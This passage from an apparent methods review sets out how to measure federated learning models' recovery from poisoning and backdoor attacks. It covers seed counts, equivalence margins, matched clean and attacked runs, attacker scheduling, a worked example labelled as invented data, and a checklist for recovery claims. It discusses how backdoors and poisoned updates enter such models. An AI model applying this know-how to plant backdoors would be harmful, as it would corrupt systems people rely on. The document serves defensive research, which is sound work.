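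Their intervals imply that the paired differences had standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.9 points in the first three comparisons, so 10 to 15 seeds could give useful answers at such a narrow margin. The differences may vary more when one model in each pair has been attacked. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and the true gap is zero, an experimenter needs about 7 seeds for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points, 21 for one point and 80 for half a point.

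If the experimenter would welcome an attacked model that performs better than the clean one, only the upper limit of the interval matters, and the test against a gap of ε or more is enough. Attack success needs its own margin. The experimenter has to set each margin before seeing the results, because almost any data will pass if the margin is wide enough.

Some runs may also fail to recover even when attacked and clean runs are equivalent on average. If the gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about a quarter of the attacked runs are more than one point behind their clean partners. An operator with only one live system cannot average over seeds, so experimenters should report the individual gaps too. In the experiment by Naseer and colleagues, the uncertainty in the worst hospital's score was nearly twice as large under one method as under FedAvg, a difference that could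 not have been measured from a single run.

### Comparing recovery times

Training times reported by Yang and colleagues show that leaving out unfinished runs can reverse a comparison between two methods. They recorded how many rounds it took to reach a target accuracy on each of the five data splits, with a limit of 500 rounds. SCAFFOLD is a variant of FedAvg that corrects for differences between clients.

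| Method | Rounds to target on the five splits | Average of completed runs | Median of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 340, 301, 416, 189, 415 | 332 | 340 |
| SCAFFOLD | over 500, 412, over 500, 193, 175 | 260 | 412 |

SCAFFOLD looks faster if the unfinished runs are left out and slower if they are included. The targets also favoured FedAvg. Yang and colleagues set each one just below FedAvg's best accuracy on that split, so FedAvg was certain to finish every time. A recovery target should not depend on the results of either method being compared.

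The Kaplan–Meier curve from the previous section works well for such data, with one curve for each repair method. The curves are very uncertain when there are few runs. If three of five runs recover within the limit, the 95% interval for the true recovery rate is 15% to 95%. If twelve of twenty do, it is 36% to 81%.

The log-rank test compares whole curves. At each recovery time, it compares the number of recoveries under each method with the number expected if both methods had the same chance of recovery. The standard version treats all runs as independent. If the methods share seeds, the experimenter should use a stratified version, which compares runs only with others from the same seed.

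With one run per method for each seed, the test counts how often each method recovered first. Pairs in which neither run recovered are not counted. If the methods are equally fast, each is equally likely to recover first in a pair, and the chance that either method does so in all five pairs is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Five seeds therefore cannot give a significant result at the 5% level with an exact test of this kind, however large the difference. Six seeds can, because the p-value is 0.031 if the same method recovers first in all six pairs.

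### Testing many measures and rounds

Recovery experiments often combine several attacks, defences, thresholds and measures, so some differences will look significant by chance. Gwardys and colleagues ran 21 tests, covering seven measures in three settings. Eight gave p-values below 0.05, when about one would be expected to if there were no real differences. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, only four results met the stricter limit of 0.0024. All four concerned accuracy, and the apparent improvements in fairness between clients were no longer significant.

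The same caution applies to the contrast between 250 and 53 rounds that Kaur and colleagues emphasise, because they had 100 settling times to choose from.

Repeating a test at every round and stopping at the first pass has the same weakness as a first-crossing criterion. It is safer to choose one round or window beforehand and test the average gap over it. However, an experimenter who requires both accuracy and attack success to pass their equivalence tests does not need to correct for running two tests, because a false claim of recovery would require the model to pass a test it should fail.

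Researchers should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the result becomes significant raises the chance of a false finding. Gwardys and colleagues added seeds after preliminary runs, but they also analysed the new seeds separately and obtained the same result.

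## Comparing recovery across cohort sizes

To test whether sampling more clients speeds recovery, an experimenter needs a matched pair of runs, one attacked and one clean, at every cohort size, because the number of clients affects training even without an attack. Charles and colleagues found that increasing the cohort from one client per round to ten could greatly improve convergence, but that further gains usually stopped somewhere between 10 and 50. With one optimiser on CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell as the cohort grew from 50 to 400.

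The experimenter should therefore compare gaps, not attacked models. Let C be the accuracy of a clean run and A that of its attacked partner, with the cohort size as a subscript. For cohorts of 5 and 50, the comparison at a given round is

$$D = (C_5 - A_5) - (C_{50} - A_{50})$$

A positive D means that the model trained with 50 clients is closer to its own clean run.

If each system trains from scratch with its own cohort size, the larger cohort usually has a better model when the attack begins, and the attack may also damage it less. If one system then returns to normal sooner, the experimenter can't tell whether it was damaged less or repaired faster. To separate the two, the experimenter can attack one run with 5 clients per round and another with 50, save both damaged models, and continue each of them with 5 clients and with 50. Each of the four combinations needs a clean run that follows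 the same cohort sizes, with any change at the same round. If cohort size matters only through the initial damage, as in the one-parameter model of fading, recovery time will depend on the cohort size during the attack and hardly at all on the size afterwards. The same design tests whether an operator should temporarily enlarge the cohort after an attack.

### Nested sampling

The choice of clients can determine whether a run succeeds. Charles and colleagues show two runs with 200 clients per round that differed only in which clients the server drew. One trained normally, but the other's training accuracy fell by at least half in a single round.

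Nested sampling limits how much such luck can differ between cohort sizes. In each round, the experimenter puts all N clients in one random order and takes the first 5, 10, 20 or 50. Each cohort is still a fair random sample, but every smaller cohort is part of the larger ones. Suppose malicious clients are in places 4, 17 and 33 in one round's order. The four cohorts then contain 1, 1, 2 and 3 attackers, or 20%, 10%, 10% and 6% of their clients. The attacked and clean runs use the same order.

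Consider some quantity that differs between clients with variance s², such as the update each would send for one parameter. The difference between its average over m clients and its average over a larger cohort of n has variance

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ if nested}, \qquad s^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ if drawn separately}$$

where the second formula assumes a large population. Nesting cuts the variance by two thirds for cohorts of 5 and 10, but by only 18% for 5 and 50, because most of the larger cohort is new. It is therefore most useful for comparing neighbouring sizes. It also saves no computation, since a client in both cohorts receives a different model in each and has to train twice.

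### Matching the attackers

An experimenter can put a fixed number of attackers in each cohort, or make a fixed fraction of the population malicious and let sampling determine how many attackers each cohort contains. The table compares these choices for an attack lasting ten rounds. Total weight is the sum of the malicious updates' shares of the average, with all clients weighted equally.

| Attackers | Malicious updates, n = 5 | Malicious updates, n = 50 | Total weight, n = 5 | Total weight, n = 50 |
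| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per cohort | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% of the population (expected values) | 5 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If cohorts of 10 and 100 clients each contain one attacker, the larger cohort receives a tenth of the poison by weight, so it will probably recover sooner even if repair is no faster. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of backdoors at these two cohort sizes had this problem. Fixing the fraction of attackers instead keeps the expected total weight equal, but it gives the larger cohort ten times as many malicious updates. That would favour the smaller cohort if attackers multiplied their updates by the cohort size, n.

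Lian and colleagues found a similar confusion in research on distributed backdoors, in which each malicious client plants one piece of a trigger. Earlier studies had compared several attackers with one, but credited the attacks' success to splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues added a comparison in which several attackers each use the whole trigger. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning budget.

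Under one standard, two attacks are matched in updates only if they have the same number of malicious updates, number of poisoned examples and total weight. Attacks at different cohort sizes cannot meet this standard when every client has equal weight, because each update then has weight 1/n, where n is the cohort size. An experimenter therefore has to choose which quantities to match, and running both versions in the table would show how much the choice matters.

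Even with a fixed fraction of malicious clients, the number of malicious updates varies between runs. At n = 5, the ten attack rounds contain five malicious updates on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Lian and colleagues stress that exposure depends on the malicious updates that actually reach the server, so the experimenter should record them for every run.

A regular attack schedule avoids this variation. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* cites lower variance and easier comparison between methods as reasons to use one. To keep the total weight equal, the interval between attackers must shrink as the cohort grows, as in Sun and colleagues' rule. But a regular schedule also removes the occasional cohorts with several attackers, which are one of the main differences between small and large cohorts.

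### What the attackers do afterwards

In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), the malicious clients attack for a fixed number of rounds and then behave honestly. This lets researchers measure how long the backdoor lasts, but the former attackers also help repair the model. If the server excludes them instead, training loses their data, so the clean run should drop the same clients at the same round. Otherwise, the effect of the missing data will look like lasting damage from the attack.

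If the attackers remain active, the experiment measures the balance between new damage and repair. A small cohort may then appear to recover briefly only because the server happened to draw no attackers. With q = 0.1, three rounds in a row are free of attackers about 21% of the time at n = 5, but almost never at n = 50.

### Equal work and suitable learning rates

One hundred rounds require 500 client updates at n = 5 and 5,000 at n = 50. Comparing the systems after equal numbers of rounds therefore favours the larger cohort, which does ten times as much work. The smaller cohort has the advantage when updates are equal, because it gets ten times as many rounds in which to correct the model. Experimenters can plot the same runs against both rounds and updates if the small-cohort runs continue long enough to match the large-cohort runs in total updates.

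The learning rate is harder to match. Charles and colleagues trained handwriting classifiers five times at each cohort size, using learning rates tuned for 10 clients. None of the runs with 10 clients collapsed, but four of the five with 800 did. There were no attackers, so researchers without attack-free runs for comparison could easily mistake such a collapse for poisoning.

Clipping client updates, which limits their length, prevented these collapses at every cohort size. But clipping is also a defence against poisoning, so the experimenter should use it in all runs or in none. If all runs use it, the result applies only to training with clipping.

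Charles and colleagues also found that the average update shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the cohort size n grew, because different clients' updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. Operators may compensate by multiplying the server's learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the cohort grows, which is about 3.16 for a change from 5 clients to 50. The higher learning rate alone could then speed recovery, as in the one-parameter model, and might also help a five-client system if that system remained stable.

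No simple rule for scaling the learning rate with cohort size makes the comparison fair. In experiments by Charles and colleagues, square-root scaling helped on some tasks and hurt on others, while linear scaling caused training to collapse in some cases with cohorts above 100 clients. Their main results apply learning rates tuned for 50 clients to every cohort size, which may favour cohorts close to 50.

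Keeping the rate fixed shows what happens when an operator changes only the cohort size, while retuning it shows the best each size can achieve. For a retuned comparison, the experimenter should try the same number of rates at each size, choose one using only clean runs, and use it in both the clean and the attacked run.

### A worked example

The following data are invented. A server samples either 5 or 50 clients per round, and the experimenter measures accuracy every five rounds after an attack. A model counts as recovered when it is within two points of its clean run. These are the curves for one seed, in per cent:

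| Rounds after the attack | Clean, n = 5 | Attacked, n = 5 | Gap, n = 5 | Clean, n = 50 | Attacked, n = 50 | Gap, n = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 78 | 62 | 16 | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| 10 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 84 | 74 | 10 |
| 15 | 77 | 76 | 1 | 85 | 78 | 7 |
| 20 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| 25 | 79 | 76 | 3 | 85 | 82 | 3 |
| 30 | 81 | 76 | 5 | 85 | 83 | 2 |
| 35 | 80 | 79 | 1 | 86 | 84 | 2 |
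| 40 | 79 | 78 | 1 | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| 45 | 81 | 80 | 1 | 86 | 85 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the attacked model with 50 clients is 8 points more accurate than the one with 5. But the clean model with 50 clients is also 5 points more accurate than the one with 5, so D is only 3 points.

The same curves give different recovery times depending on how recovery is defined. With a fixed target of 80% accuracy, the 50-client cohort recovers in 20 rounds and the 5-client cohort in 45. This target puts the smaller cohort at a disadvantage because even its clean run is often below 80%. If recovery means the first reading at which the attacked run is within two points of the clean run, the smaller cohort takes 15 rounds and the larger one 30. The smaller cohort's result is partly luck, since its clean run happened to dip at round 15 while its attacked run rose. If the gap has to stay within two points for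 three consecutive readings, recovery takes 35 rounds with 5 clients and 30 with 50.

The next table gives recovery times in rounds for six seeds. Each difference is the time for n = 5 minus the time for n = 50, so a negative value means the smaller cohort recovered faster.

| Seed | First crossing, n = 5 | First crossing, n = 50 | Difference | Sustained return, n = 5 | Sustained return, n = 50 | Difference |
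| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | −15 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | −15 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | −10 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 | −20 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 25 | −15 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Average | 15.8 | 29.2 | −13.3 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 2.5 |

Measured by first crossing, the smaller cohort recovers 13 rounds sooner, with a 95% interval of 8 to 19 rounds. Under the sustained criterion, the larger cohort recovers 2.5 rounds sooner on average, but the interval runs from 4.7 rounds in favour of the smaller cohort to 9.7 in favour of the larger. Six seeds are too few to establish that the two are equally fast. The difference in the number of updates used is much clearer, at about 160 for the smaller cohort and 1,500 for the larger.

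The sustained criterion can be harder to meet with a small, noisy cohort, so the experimenter should check it at each cohort size on control pairs without an attack.

The target accuracy can strongly affect such results. In *VARS-FL*, Lakas and Ferrag (2026) tested ways of selecting clients for a model that detects network attacks, sampling 10 of 100 clients in each of 100 rounds. With random selection, FedAvg reached 75% accuracy after 30, 27 and 32 rounds in three seeds. It reached 80% after 99 rounds in one seed and not at all in the other two. Its final accuracy averaged 76.7%, below the higher target.

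The new method reached the 80% target in 58 to 63 rounds in all three seeds. FedAvg reached it in only one seed, and the abstract's claim of up to 36% fewer rounds comes from that seed, so it leaves out the two seeds that most favour the new method. In a recovery experiment, clean runs at every cohort size should reach and hold the target before anyone uses it to compare attacked runs.

### Pitfalls in 50 defence papers

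Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the task is too easy. Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified six pitfalls. The survey covers defences in general, but each pitfall also affects claims about recovery:

| Pitfall | Share of papers | Consequence for a recovery claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using only MNIST | About 30% | There may be little damage to repair |
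| Giving clients similar data | About 50% | Attacks do less damage, and extra clients add little variety |
| Using FedSGD, in which clients send one gradient per round | About 40% | Slow training gives attackers more rounds and lengthens recovery |
| Not testing cross-device training | 76% | The experiment may involve no client sampling |
| Using only simple attacks | About 40% | Recovery from stronger attacks remains unknown |
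| Not reporting results per client | 96% | Some clients may still have a poor model |

The MNIST figure comes from the 2025 survey. In their 2023 version, Khan and colleagues describe the same 30% of papers as basing most of their conclusions on MNIST. Khan and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients and found that a strong attack lowered accuracy by 2 points on MNIST, 17 on FEMNIST and 32 on CIFAR-10. With a recovery margin of two points, the MNIST model would count as recovered before any repair began.

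Simple attacks include random noise, changed labels and updates with reversed signs. A model that recovers from one of these may not recover from an attack designed to defeat the server's aggregation rule. Even among the attacks that Mapakshi and colleagues tested, the same network recovered from one but not the other.

How much the data differs between clients also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues found that a strong attack lowered accuracy by 8 points when clients' data differed moderately and by 27 when it differed greatly, although accuracy without an attack was almost the same. Similar client data can also hide a benefit of large cohorts, because averaging over more clients removes less noise when their updates are already similar.

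Tests with realistic numbers of clients can lead to the opposite conclusion. On a language task with over 340,000 clients, 50 of them sampled per round, an attack substantially damaged plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious but did no damage when fewer than 2% were. An attacker would need to control more than 60,000 devices to reach 20%, so a recovery experiment at that fraction may describe a situation that a large phone network is unlikely to face.

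Overall accuracy can obscure differences in damage between classes. Khan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on data in which one class had ten times as many examples as each of the others. An attack lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, but average accuracy across classes fell from 52% to 27%. A model could regain most of its overall accuracy by recovering on the common class alone.

The number of seeds matters greatly when cohorts are small, though it is not among the six pitfalls. *FedAdaVR*, which samples five clients per round, discloses that many of its results come from a single seed and reports a standard deviation only for those from two or three seeds.

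In one repeated experiment on an uneven split of CIFAR-10, FedAvg's mean accuracy was 35.4%, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points. Two runs at 10.0% and 60.8% would give exactly these figures, and 10% is random guessing on ten classes, so one run probably failed completely while the other trained normally. With this much variation in a recovery experiment, a single seed could suggest either that the model recovered or that it didn't.

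### A checklist for recovery claims

A paper that claims a model recovers faster with one cohort size or repair method than another should give the following information. If an item is missing, readers should consider whether that item could explain the result.

1. The number of clients N, the cohort size n, the number of malicious clients f, and how the server draws each cohort.
2. The type and timing of the attack, the number of malicious updates that reached the server in each run, and their total weight.
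3. Whether the attackers leave, behave honestly or continue after the attack.
4. A clean run for each attacked run at the same cohort size, with a list of the random choices they share.
5. Whether all cohort sizes start recovery from the same damaged model.
6. The reference level, the margin, how long the model must stay within it, and how often the experimenter measures it.
7. Ordinary accuracy and, for a backdoor, the attack success rate of both the attacked and the clean model.
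8. Recovery time in both rounds and client updates.
9. The limit on the length of each run and the number of runs that did not recover.
10. The learning rates, the number of settings tried at each cohort size, and any clipping.
11. The number of seeds, the result for each one, and an interval for the difference, with a clear label on any result from a single seed.
12. Results on a task harder than MNIST, with uneven client data and an attack designed for the aggregation rule, broken down by client or class.
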